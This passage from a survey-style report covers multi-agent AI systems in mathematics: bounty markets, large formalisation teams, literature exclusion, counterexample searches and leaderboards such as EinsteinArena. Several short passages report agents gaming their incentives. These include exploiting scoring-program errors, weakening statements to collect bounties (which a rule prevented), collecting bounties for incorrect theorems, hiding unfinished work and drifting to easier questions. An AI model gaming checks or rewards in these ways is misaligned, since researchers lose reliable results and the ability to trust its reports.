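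One agent first translated the statements of 230 definitions and 393 theorems and estimated how hard each proof would be. These estimates set the bounties, which totaled about 45,000 units of simulated money. Four agents called Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dave then competed to collect them. An agent could pay a tenth of a theorem's bounty to reserve it for 24 hours, and could hold up to ten reservations at a time. It could also state a new lemma and offer a bounty for its proof. Everything went into a common file. Agents could add proofs to it but could not change existing definitions or statements. This rule kept them from making a theorem easier to prove and then collecting its bounty.

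The agents wrote about 39,000 lines a day at a total cost of roughly $150. A single agent working on an earlier part of the same book averaged about 7,000 lines a day. Brown and colleagues call the comparison rough because the material and the period were different. Line count is also a poor measure of progress, since a longer proof isn't necessarily better.

The market moved little work between agents. Of the money paid out on bounties set by agents, 71% went to the agent that had offered the bounty. Much of the cooperation was unpaid. Alice's proof that the fundamental group (a way of describing the loops in a space) is a group used 11 of Bob's minor theorems, none of which carried a bounty. Sharing results this way required only the common file.

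Rewards also created problems of their own:

- Bob had almost finished a proof of 3,716 lines but had no reservations left. Alice replaced it with a complete proof and collected the bounty. The project got its theorem, but an agent that can lose its reward this way has a reason to hide unfinished work.
- Charlie used the wrong version of the proof checker and collected bounties for incorrect theorems. The researchers had to reset Charlie's balance and tighten the rules.
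- Charlie also wrote 800 lines for an exercise that paid only 10 units. The textbook gave no proofs for its exercises, so the estimates of their difficulty were badly off.

The last problem would be worse in research, because an open problem has no known proof on which to base a price.

The ban on changing definitions also prevented agents from correcting a flawed one. The initial translation defined cosine and sine as any pair of continuous functions that satisfy certain identities. The constant functions 1 and 0 also satisfy them, so the definition did not guarantee that the pair ever moves around a circle. The agents failed to prove a central theorem about loops on a circle, and Brown and colleagues suspect this definition was part of the reason. An agent could have added a correct definition under a new name, but none did.

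### A thousand agents and a known theorem

Anthropic has tried a much larger team with a simpler structure, also on known mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes two projects that formalised the proof in Lean.

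The first project, published in September 2026, took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. A platform called Prove2Me solved this by linking each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. Any agent could split a statement further or ask which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Each piece had its own file, so agents did not overwrite one another's work.

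The second project used neither the platform nor the researcher's direction. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers. The agents kept finished proofs in a common code repository and used a shared database to claim tasks, keep notes and log completed work. The researchers chose a database partly because it can handle many agents writing at once. They also gave each agent its own virtual machine, because more than half of their earlier runs with 100 agents on one machine had run out of memory, disk space or processor time.

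The team finished in 28.7 hours with about a third as many output tokens, or roughly 2 million per agent, and its proof was one seventh as long. This shows that 1,000 agents can coordinate with ordinary tools, but not that a database works better than Prove2Me, because the second team also had a newer model, 47 proved lemmas from the first project and a list of 59 intermediate milestones. People had therefore already done an important part of the coordinator's job by dividing the theorem into useful steps.

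Martin and colleagues do not describe a run by a single agent. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would take about 230 days to write 2 billion tokens, but it is unknown whether it would need that many.

### Google's teams and open problems

Google offers teams of agents to the public through /teamwork, a feature of Antigravity, its tool for working with coding agents. According to 雷峰网's *Google 又把 Agent 玩出新高度*, an orchestrator divides the task, a critic looks for errors and a challenger constructs counterexamples. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* presents results on open problems in mathematics, chemistry and software. All of them came from collaborations with human experts, so they don't show what the agents would have achieved without that help.

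Google DeepMind used a different system, Cogentic, for a harder problem in number theory. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this rule fails in many larger number systems, including most of those that contain the square root of a negative integer. A number system's class group measures how badly the rule fails there. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted several statistics of these groups. One prediction is that, for every odd prime ℓ, the class groups of number systems with a square root of a negative integer contain an average of exactly 2 elements that give zero when ℓ copies are added together.

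Mathematicians proved this for ℓ = 3 in 1971, but for ℓ = 5 they could not even show that the average stays below some fixed limit. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind published a proof on December 2, 2026, that the average is exactly 2. The proof and a companion paper total 261 pages, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026).

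新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) gives the most detailed description of the team, Cogentic, which combines a coordinator with a shared store. In each round, the coordinator picks several directions and separate agents write draft proofs. Some reviewers check each draft on its own. Others compare drafts from the same round to look for shared mistakes, which should help with blind spots that all copies of a model have. If a draft fails, the reviewers can still save any lemma that passes a second check. A permanent ledger records these lemmas and the dead ends.

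The coordinator must not guess the answer or favor one mathematical approach. This is nearly the opposite of the policy in Danus, whose coordinator regularly queries a stronger model for strategy. A neutral coordinator is less likely to direct all the agents to the same wrong approach, but it may also be slower to concentrate them on the right one. Nobody seems to have compared the two policies on the same problems.

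Cogentic first proved that the average grows no faster than a power of a logarithm, and then that it stays bounded. After the researchers pushed Cogentic to look for the exact value, it showed that the average is greater than 1 and then proved that it equals 2. An important step was to replace the condition 5x = 0 with two simpler ones, 2x = y and 2y = −x, which are together equivalent to it. This brought the problem closer to the case of ℓ = 3, which mathematicians already understood.

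The only outside mathematician was Carlo Pagano of Concordia University, who is also a visiting researcher at DeepMind. Radar Digital says Pagano guided the whole project, but 新智元 reports that Pagano grasped the main idea only after Cogentic had finished its long proof. Pagano then turned that idea into a general method for every odd prime, which the agents had not done with their shared store of lemmas, and gave the method back to them. Cogentic used it to prove the companion paper's result, and a second system, Aletheia 2, used it to improve the best known bound for ℓ = 7.

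Neither 新智元 nor Radar Digital reports how many agents were used, what the run cost, or how a single Gemini 4 agent did on the same problem. Cogentic can also produce new results without a mathematician. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) reports that Google had published six papers a week earlier that the system wrote from the problem statements alone. One of them gives the first fast method for factoring large numbers that makes no random choices and whose running time does not depend on an unproved assumption.

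## Withholding the literature from agents

Agents on a team can build on published work as well as on each other's results. Literature exclusion means keeping them from reading published work on a problem while they try to solve it.

One reason to withhold the literature from agents is to get unusual ideas. Papers on a famous open problem mostly describe approaches that did not solve it, and an agent that reads them may use its budget on small variations of them. Papers also pass on experts' expectations about the answer, which are sometimes wrong. The other reason is to show that the agents found a result themselves rather than looking it up.

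### Four kinds of exclusion

The simplest way to withhold the literature is to block search by running the agents on a machine without a network connection. This also cuts them off from standard theorems and definitions they may need.

Removing specific papers is narrower, but it can miss a solution in a paper that never mentions the problem. The website erdosproblems.com lists more than a thousand questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors noticing. A filter that removed every paper citing Erdős's question could easily have missed it.

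Experimenters can avoid filtering the literature by choosing problems with no published solution. These can be open problems, or problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. First Proof uses the second kind, and Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes their solutions as never posted online. However, a partial solution to one problem was online. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that the organisers had tested their first questions on language models to check that no answers were in the training data, but that Martin Hairer, one of the organisers, had overlooked a partial proof in an archived copy of Hairer's website.

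Checking novelty afterwards lets the agents read anything, so it does nothing to push them towards unusual ideas. It also can't prove that a result is new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a search by a forum user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier proofs of supposedly new AI results. This time KoishiChan found no earlier proof, but one may still exist. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that "new" only means that a result did not turn up in the literature the searchers could reach. Agents often can't access papers behind a paywall.

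### Forgotten proofs

Literature search can be the most productive thing an agent does. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney thought Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to be open, so he asked ChatGPT about it and got a reference to a published solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten supposedly open problems for which Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI found solutions this way, and ten more for which they found notable partial progress. By early 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved. Scientific American attributes most of that help to a kind of literature search.

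Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia can search the literature while it generates, checks and revises proofs. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran it on the 700 problems still listed as open on the Erdős problems website. Its built-in verifier passed 212 answers, of which people could grade 200. Only 63 were correct, and 50 of those answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended. The other 13 included both old and new results.

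| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia located a published solution | 5 |
| Aletheia found a solution, and people later found an earlier one in the literature | 3 |
| Aletheia solved part of the problem, with no earlier solution known | 3 |
| Aletheia solved the whole problem, with no earlier solution known | 2 |

Eight of the 13 problems already had published solutions. Checking for novelty was the longest and hardest part of the project, and it cut the number of apparently new results from nine to five. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* now credits Aletheia with four. Feng and colleagues think it quite likely that people had also found the remaining solutions but had not considered them worth publishing.

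An old proof is as good as a new one to someone who only wants the answer, and agents without access to papers might spend days rediscovering it. Published work also supplies problems and techniques. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a research area but no ideas. The agents collected papers, chose problems from them, borrowed their methods and extended their results. The agents' searches also showed that some of their own results were already known, and the researchers set those aside.

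### What a model learned in training

None of the four kinds of exclusion removes what a model learned in training. For the three rediscoveries in the table, Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had taken the published solution from a paper during the run. They could not rule out that the model had learned the solution in training and reproduced it without credit, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

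A proof checker cannot detect copying, because a copied proof is just as valid as an original one. Aletheia found a counterexample that settled Erdős problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro, working with the Aristotle system, later found the same one. People then discovered that the problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.

A model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had published when its training data ended, though it can still have memorised the method. Problem 728 seems to have had no earlier solution, but Kevin Barreto, who helped to obtain the AI proof, stresses that its argument closely follows earlier human work.

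*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often this happens. The experiment used 1,214 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One model turned each abstract into a problem statement that left out the solution. Another model then proposed a solution without any search and revised it in response to criticism. All the models' training data ended before the submission deadline.

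A language model judged whether the proposals matched the published methods. The best solver's match rate was 75% to 84% when conceptually similar methods counted, and 15% to 20% when only functionally equivalent methods did. So even without access to papers, a model often proposed an approach similar to the published one. The higher figures may be inflated, because a problem statement written from an abstract can contain hints about the solution, and because the best solver, GPT-OSS-120B, was also the judge. The models tested are also far behind current ones.

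A stricter test would need a model that had never seen the relevant mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes one such test, the "AlphaZero Test" proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. A theorem prover would have to prove or disprove the Ramanujan conjecture, which concerns the size of certain whole numbers, given only its elementary statement and no outside data or theory. Mathematicians proved the conjecture decades ago, so an ordinary language model would already have learned about the proof. The test would require a new system trained without the proof, and probably without much of the mathematics that makes today's models useful.

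### Experiments with and without the literature

The most direct comparison available is for single agents. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) asked language model agents to prove or disprove open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, using Lean. For a random set of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 each, some agents received an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. The papers made no difference to the number of conjectures solved.

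This is weak evidence about harder problems. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention, and for 47% of them the encyclopedia entry on the sequence listed no links or references, so there was little relevant literature to read and no standard approach to avoid. An agent that found a useful theorem in a paper might also have had to prove it again in Lean before using it. About a third of the conjectures were solved, so the standard error for 100 of them is close to five percentage points, and the test could have missed a small benefit or harm.

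Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a team of agents. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents had a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI does not report running a group without it.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI that gives agents papers to read but no solution to find. The benchmark is meant to avoid contamination, which here means that a problem's solution is already in the literature and so probably in the model's training data. Thomas Bloom, who runs erdosproblems.com, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and important enough that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The agents had no network connection but could all read the same 476,000 papers, published up to 2022. With one attempt and $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while four other models solved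 none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets and different set-ups, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

An agent with access to papers can still prove something that experts didn't expect, as GPT-6 Astra did with number 74, one of the two conjectures from the scored run. The conjecture concerns networks in which, after removing a few links from any finite piece, two colours are enough to give linked points in that piece different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however few links one had to remove. GPT-6 Astra proved that if the number of removed links grows slowly enough with the size of the piece, three colours are always enough.

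The agent disproved the conjecture in all six attempts, using three distinct arguments according to Adamczewski and Bloom's first assessment. Its four proofs of another conjecture, number 126, also used three distinct arguments. Access to the literature therefore did not lead the agent to the same argument every time, although nobody has measured how many different arguments it would have found without that access.

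### The reproduction without internet

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, produced by an internal version of Astra. Within 24 hours, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved half of them with Claude Fable. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Alpöge, who described the set-up as fully autonomous, with a generic prompt, no internet and extra precautions against leaks.

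Fable was already public when OpenAI released its solutions, so Fable had not learned them in training. Alpöge thought the two models had found essentially the same argument for only one of the five problems (Ehrhart's conjecture on the volume of convex bodies), which makes copying even less likely. An agent can evidently solve hard research problems without looking anything up.

But the experiment does not show that Fable is as capable as Astra, or that agents work just as well without the internet. Astra had already solved these problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, so Alpöge started from a list that left out the failures. The list also showed that these problems were within reach, much as the rumour later did for Navier–Stokes. The statement that thezvi quotes does not give the number or cost of Fable's attempts. *OpenAI's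 New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) calls for a like-for-like public comparison and notes that OpenAI has not said how many problems it tried or what its failed attempts cost. Measuring the effect of the internet would require running Fable on the same problems with search switched on.

Agents without internet access may also still know the literature from training. One of the five problems is to determine how quickly the chance of winning a two-player quantum game many times in parallel falls as the number of games grows. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker result in 2016, says Astra's proof starts where Yuen's paper left off. A model that learned that paper in training could start from the same place offline.

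### A team that uses both

A team can give some agents access to papers and withhold it from others. It makes sense to search for an existing solution before either group starts. If a search costs $3 per problem and a full attempt costs $300, searching saves money when it finds solutions to more than one problem in 100. Feng and colleagues found published solutions to eight of 700 problems, or 1.1%, and Sawhney and Sellke had identified ten others two months earlier.

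If the search finds nothing, one group would work without a network connection or papers. Its prompt would need to state every definition and convention, because ambiguous terms were a common reason Aletheia answered the wrong question. The other group would read freely and collect known techniques, partial results and explanations of why earlier attempts failed.

At first, ideas should go mainly from the group without papers to the group with papers. The group with papers could then warn that a step is false, ideally by giving only a counterexample, since a longer explanation would reveal the approaches that the team is trying to avoid. A shared store like the one in Danus would have to record which facts came from published work and hide those facts from the group without papers. If that group stalls, the team could give it access to the whole store.

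A fresh agent with full access to the literature would check novelty at the end. It should look for the exact statement, equivalent statements, more general theorems that include the result, and earlier uses of the method. Specialists would still need to check any results that still appear new, as they did for Aletheia. Logs of every page each agent opened would show whether the agents denied access had looked anything up, but not what their model had learned in training.

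More agents should read the literature when a problem is little studied, because a forgotten solution may exist and there is hardly a standard approach to avoid. The case for withholding papers is stronger when many people have tried a problem and failed in similar ways. An experiment could test agents with and without access to the literature on a few dozen problems of each kind, using the same model and budget and keeping the two groups apart throughout. It would also provide the comparison that is missing for teams.

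## Searching for counterexamples and constructions

Keeping papers away from some agents can stop a team from inheriting experts' expectations. So can having some agents try to refute what the others are trying to prove. The refuting agents usually look for a counterexample, an object that shows the statement is false. Agents can use similar methods to look for constructions, which are objects that set a record, such as a denser packing of spheres.

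### Provers and refuters

When nobody knows whether a statement is true, looking for a counterexample is often worthwhile because it can cost much less than attempting a proof. Suppose a search costs r and finds a counterexample with probability d, and a proof attempt costs P. Searching first avoids the proof attempt with probability d, so it saves money on average when d > r/P. If a proof attempt costs 20 times as much as a search, the chance of finding a counterexample only has to exceed 5%. Running the search and the proof attempt at the same time saves less money but more time, and it lets the agents working on each use what the others find.

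A refuter can use a failed proof to find a counterexample. For example, a prover might try to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards, which holds up to n = 39. It might try to show that no smaller prime divides the value, but it would get stuck at 41. The expression equals n(n + 1) + 41, so 41 divides it whenever 41 divides n or n + 1. The first such case is n = 0, where the value is 41 itself, which is prime. The next is n = 40, which is a counterexample because the value is 41 × 41.

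A counterexample can also redirect a proof. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three kinds of worker. Forward workers build proofs, backward scouts look for conditions sufficient to reach the goal, and adversarial scouts look for counterexamples to individual steps. Adversarial scouts try to refute a claim before reading its proof, so that the prover's reasoning does not influence them.

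One of their problems, which Joseph Yukich posed in 1989, starts with equal piles of sand at n random points in a square. The minimum cost of spreading the sand evenly is on the scale of √(log n / n). Yukich asked whether the cost divided by this scale converges to a single number as n grows. Mathematicians knew the answer for a square whose opposite edges are joined, so the workers tried to transfer it to an ordinary square.

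The cost can be computed from "height maps", which assign a height to every point and must not slope too steeply. The workers wanted to adjust the maps near the edges so that opposite edges matched, using one correction for all maps with the same edge heights. They got stuck, and the adversarial scout then found out why. Any such correction has to slope somewhere, and some map with the same edge heights is already as steep as allowed at that spot. Meanwhile, the backward scout had worked out that the proof only needed to preserve an average of the best scores, not every map. The workers switched to half the difference between pairs of similar maps, which keeps that average and is easy to flatten at the edges. This led to a proof that Lean has checked.

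Huang and colleagues also used their system to solve two other longstanding problems, on which Danus, the agent team described earlier, had reached only conditional results. The two systems ran under different conditions, so the scouts may not explain the difference in results. As a better test, Huang and colleagues suggest restarting several versions of the system from the same stalled proof, with the same model and budget.

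Agents can also combine the two roles. In *Bolzano* (Balko, Grebík and colleagues, 2026), several agents work in parallel, each looking for both proofs and counterexamples, and a verifier decides what enters their shared notes. The system disproved a conjecture from a 2020 workshop, then proposed a corrected version and proved some bounds for it. Balko and colleagues found it particularly good at finding counterexamples, but they did not measure how much it improves on a single chat with the same models.

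### Google's AI co-mathematician

Google's AI co-mathematician can assign separate agents to prove a statement and to refute it. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinator that agrees on the exact question with a mathematician and then opens parallel workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can search the literature, start coding agents or ask Gemini Deep Think for a proof. Reviewer agents must approve each workstream's report, and the system saves failed attempts.

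The mathematician Marc Lackenby used it on an open question about finite groups. A presentation describes a group by generators and equations between them, called relations. For example, one generator a with the relation a⁵ = 1 gives a group of five elements. Without that relation, the powers of a never repeat and the group is infinite. The question was whether every finite group has a presentation in which removing any single relation makes the group infinite.

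The system opened one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. The workstream that eventually succeeded began with a computer search for presentations that lack the property, and found two. Its coordinator recognised that these did not disprove the statement, because the same groups could have other presentations with the property. During the review, a reviewer agent noticed a method that could prove the statement, so the workstream switched to trying to prove it. It then proved the statement, though the proof had a gap that a reviewer flagged and Lackenby knew how to fill.

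An agent assigned to look for a counterexample should therefore be free to switch to looking for a proof. The case does not show that the second workstream was necessary, since a single agent could have run the same computer search and then made the same switch.

In May 2026 the co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%) in Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. This was a record at the time, but newer models score far higher on FrontierMath. The system was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 19%. Google credits the parallel workstreams, the reviews and the tools for the increase. However, the co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, while the benchmark's usual set-up caps tokens. Much of the gain could therefore have come from extra computation.

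### Propose, score, vary, explain

A search for a construction usually runs in a loop. An agent proposes an object, a program scores it, and the system keeps the best objects and makes variations of them. Once the scores are good enough, an agent or a mathematician tries to explain why the best object works.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, automated most of this loop. A language model writes and modifies programs that build the objects, and the highest-scoring programs become the starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. The same loop can search for counterexamples. Terence Tao values AlphaEvolve for quickly testing whether an inequality fails before anyone tries to prove it (Google DeepMind, 2026).

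The kissing number problem is a good example of the loop. It asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. On a table, six coins fit around a seventh. In 11 dimensions, where a point is a list of 11 numbers, nobody knows the maximum. The record stood at 582 for about 40 years. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* credits Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral researcher, with raising it to 592, and AlphaEvolve then reached 593.

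According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve scored each arrangement of outer spheres by adding up the overlaps between them. Each sphere has radius 1 and its centre lies at distance 2 from the origin, so two overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart. A total of zero means the arrangement is valid.

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public website where agents from different owners further improved the record. Each problem on the site has a scoring program, a leaderboard and a forum, and any agent can download the best solutions. For some time, several agents refined the same general arrangement of 594 spheres, which had a total overlap of about 0.156. Then the agent alpha_omega_agents submitted a different arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119.

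Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, built on this result by replacing the score with a smoother function that standard software could minimise, and the overlap fell to about 10⁻⁵⁰. This was still not zero, but many of the quantities that describe the angles between spheres were now extremely close to whole numbers. Rounding them, so that 1.9999… became 2, made the arrangement exactly valid. Together AI, the company behind the site, credits several agents with this last step.

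The researchers then had agents extend the result. The agents reached 600 spheres fairly easily, then got stuck. One agent compared the valid arrangements and found that they all shared the same 496 spheres. This suggested a wider family of coordinates to search, which led to 604 spheres by April 11, 2026.

### Why scores suit teams

A numerical score makes results easy to share. An agent can start from another's construction without reading how it was found, and can rescore it instead of trusting the agent that submitted it. Near misses also have scores, so agents can share partial progress. A half-finished proof is harder to evaluate, and the next agent has to read it. A team searching for constructions can therefore communicate its results in very few tokens.

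A shared score can also keep a team stuck. The agents that polished the 0.156 arrangement were like a single agent that keeps returning to one idea, and the leaderboard gave them a reason to continue. Agents can exploit mistakes in a scoring program too. The EinsteinArena researchers had to correct their scoring program when submissions exposed numerical edge cases.

By May 2026, agents had set records on 11 of the site's 15 problems. Some gains were tiny, such as a rise from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721 in the score for placing 50 points far apart on a sphere. Nobody can compare these results fairly with those of single agents, because the agents' owners do not have to identify themselves or report what they spent. Microsoft's *CORAL* offers a more controlled comparison, but its baseline is systems that follow fixed rules for varying the best candidates. CORAL's agents, which share a memory and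 decide for themselves what to try, improved solutions 3 to 10 times as fast as those systems.

Single agents can use scores just as well as teams can. In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a multi-agent system to improve bounds on the kissing number in 19 dimensions, including 49 to 55. Two months later, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) reported further bounds from a single agent. The paper's human author chose the approach and the experiments.

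A single agent can set some records with little or no search system. A Ramsey number R(*a*, *b*) is the smallest number of points for which every red-and-blue colouring of the links between them contains *a* points joined only by red links or *b* points joined only by blue ones. One colouring that avoids both proves a lower bound. In *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (2026), one Codex agent found such a colouring of 343 points for R(8, 10) within two hours of first being asked to improve a bound. GPT-6 Pro found three more colourings in separate chats, each from a one-sentence prompt. Communication between agents has little to add when independent attempts succeed this easily.

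### The Station

The Station (Chung and Du, 2025) is a shared environment in which agents do research without a coordinator. It runs in steps called ticks. At each tick, every active agent (there are usually six) receives new information and responds. Agents choose their own questions, run experiments and send messages. They also publish papers in an internal archive, so agents that join later can build on earlier work.

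In August 2026, a study of the Station reported on 12 construction problems from AlphaEvolve's catalogue and two other case studies. The agents ran on models from different families and took periodic "holidays", when they put their work aside and received random prompts meant to encourage new ideas. They obtained new results on five problems.

| Problem | What it asks | New result |
|---|---|---|
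| Finite-field Kakeya sets | How small can a set be if it contains a line in every direction, in a finite grid whose coordinates wrap around? | an infinite family of sets |
| Kissing number in dimension 11 | How many spheres can touch a central one? | new exact arrangements of 604 spheres |
| Discretised Kakeya needle | How little area can thin shapes pointing in many directions cover? | a record |
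| Sign uncertainty | How soon can a function and its Fourier transform both stop changing sign? | a record |
| Minimum overlap | How evenly can one spread the differences between two sets of numbers? | a better lower bound |

The agents also found infinite families of colourings for a variant of the Ramsey problem and proved theorems that explain how some of their constructions work. The kissing number result is less impressive than it looks, because EinsteinArena had already reached 604 spheres in April, and the Station's arrangements were new but contained no more spheres than that.

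The goal of the minimum-overlap problem, which Erdős posed in 1955, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that the most common difference a − b, with a in A and b in B, occurs as few times as possible. Small cases are easy to try by hand. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4} gives the differences −2, −3, −1 and −2, so −2 occurs twice. The split A = {1, 4} and B = {2, 3} gives −1, −2, 2 and 1, each only once, which is the best possible.

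For large n, the smallest achievable count is a fixed fraction of n, and the problem is to find that fraction. A good split proves an upper bound, but a lower bound is harder to prove because it has to hold for every split. Erdős's lower bound of 0.25 comes from averaging. There are n² pairs and fewer than 4n possible differences, so some difference must occur at least n/4 times. Weighting some differences more than others can produce a better bound. The weights then serve as a certificate, and an agent can search for them and a program can score them much like a construction.

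*AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) used a broadly similar method to raise the lower bound from 0.379005 to 0.37912. The best upper bound it lists, 0.380871, came from EinsteinArena. The Station's agents worked on the lower bound, and the study reports a substantial improvement to it.

The study's abstract mentions neither a single-agent control nor the cost of the runs. Its results are good evidence that a mixed team without a coordinator can do original mathematics, but they don't show whether one of those agents could have done the same with the team's whole budget.

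### When there is no cheap score

The Station needed changes before it could work on questions without a score, because agents working on such questions tend to drift towards easier ones. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, added a supervisor agent to keep the others on their chosen directions and had every agent reassess its work every 50 ticks. They gave the agents the questions from three machine-learning papers, withheld the findings and switched off the internet.

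The Station rediscovered 62.7% of the papers' findings on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates to others, rediscovered 15.4%, and three versions of AI Scientist-v2 rediscovered between 14.4% and 20.6%. On one of the three tasks, removing both additions lowered the Station's result from 75.8% to 57.9%. The systems had equal time for experiments, but the Station mixed three model families while each version of AI Scientist-v2 used one, and none of the baselines was a single ordinary agent.

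Some counterexamples are easy to check, but searching for them produces no partial progress for a team to share. The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant (a measure of local stretching) is a nonzero constant must have a polynomial inverse. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, on July 19, 2026. A computer can confirm it by calculating the determinant and checking that the map sends two different points to the same place. But there is no obvious way to score how close a failed map came to being a counterexample.

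Some conjectures cannot be refuted by a finite example. Erdős conjectured that if every subset of a set of n positive whole numbers has a different sum, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, then the largest number is at least c · 2ⁿ for some fixed c above zero. No single set can refute this, because the bound holds for that set if c is small enough. A refutation needs an infinite family of sets and a proof that covers all of them. *New approaches to the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem* (Hasratyan and Ruszinkó, 2026) mentions that GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in 2026.

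The unit-distance conjecture is another case where finite scores would have been a poor guide. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. Noga Alon, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), calls this the common belief.

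On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. This was a general reasoning model, with no search system built for the problem. Will Sawin then showed that some arrangements of n points have at least a constant times n^1.014114 unit distances (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). The best known upper bound is still of order n^(4/3).

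The new exponent gives more unit distances than the grid only for enormous n. If c and the other constants are set to 1 for illustration, this happens when log log n exceeds about 71, and n then has more than 10³⁰ digits. A program that counted unit distances in sets small enough to store would probably have rated the grid higher and led a team of agents away from the answer. Proving the singularities in versions C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem also required an argument about a limit that no finite simulation could settle.

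In *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem*, the Mathematical Association of America attributes the success to the model working from the hypothesis that Erdős was wrong and applying known methods until one worked. A team can guarantee that some agent starts from such a hypothesis by assigning one to try to disprove the statement, even when experts are confident it is true. To apply known methods in this way, that agent needs to reason about whole families of objects.

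Agents can sometimes find a pattern in finite cases and prove that it holds generally, as the Station's agents did for Kakeya sets, but they often fall short. *SqueezeBench* (2026) asked agents, mostly running Claude Fable 5.1, to improve 20 bounds on mathematical quantities. The agents improved all 20 starting bounds, but nine of the results were still weaker than the best published bounds for large n. Some of the accepted improvements changed only the less important terms of a formula. One of these raised a bound at n = 100 from 8,143 to 8,210.

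## Combining ideas from different fields and different models

Some problems may need two known ideas that rarely appear together, such as one from number theory and one from probability. A common argument for teams is that agents with different specialisms, or built on different models, start from different ideas. They could then share those ideas and try combinations that none of them would try alone.

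How plausible this is depends on how the agents differ. A researcher can tell one agent to act as a topologist and another as a statistician (diversity by prompt, or role). The researcher can also give the agents different papers to read (diversity by information), or run them on models with different training (diversity by model).

### Roles and reading

Giving agents different roles is the easiest approach to set up, but all copies of a model have had the same training, so the "topologist" knows as much statistics as the "statistician". A role can change which ideas an agent tries first, but it can't supply knowledge that the other copies lack.

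Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a related result. Let Y be the right answer, X the text that every agent reads, and X₁, …, X_K the evidence that only one agent each receives. Write I(Y; Z | X) for the information that Z provides about Y to someone who already has X. Then

if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X) = 0, then I(Y; messages | X) = 0

The agents compute their messages from the evidence, so the messages can't add information about the answer that the evidence didn't contain. But messages can be essential when each agent sees only part of the evidence. Suppose three agents each see one random bit, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew only two of the bits could only guess, so it needs all three to work out the answer.

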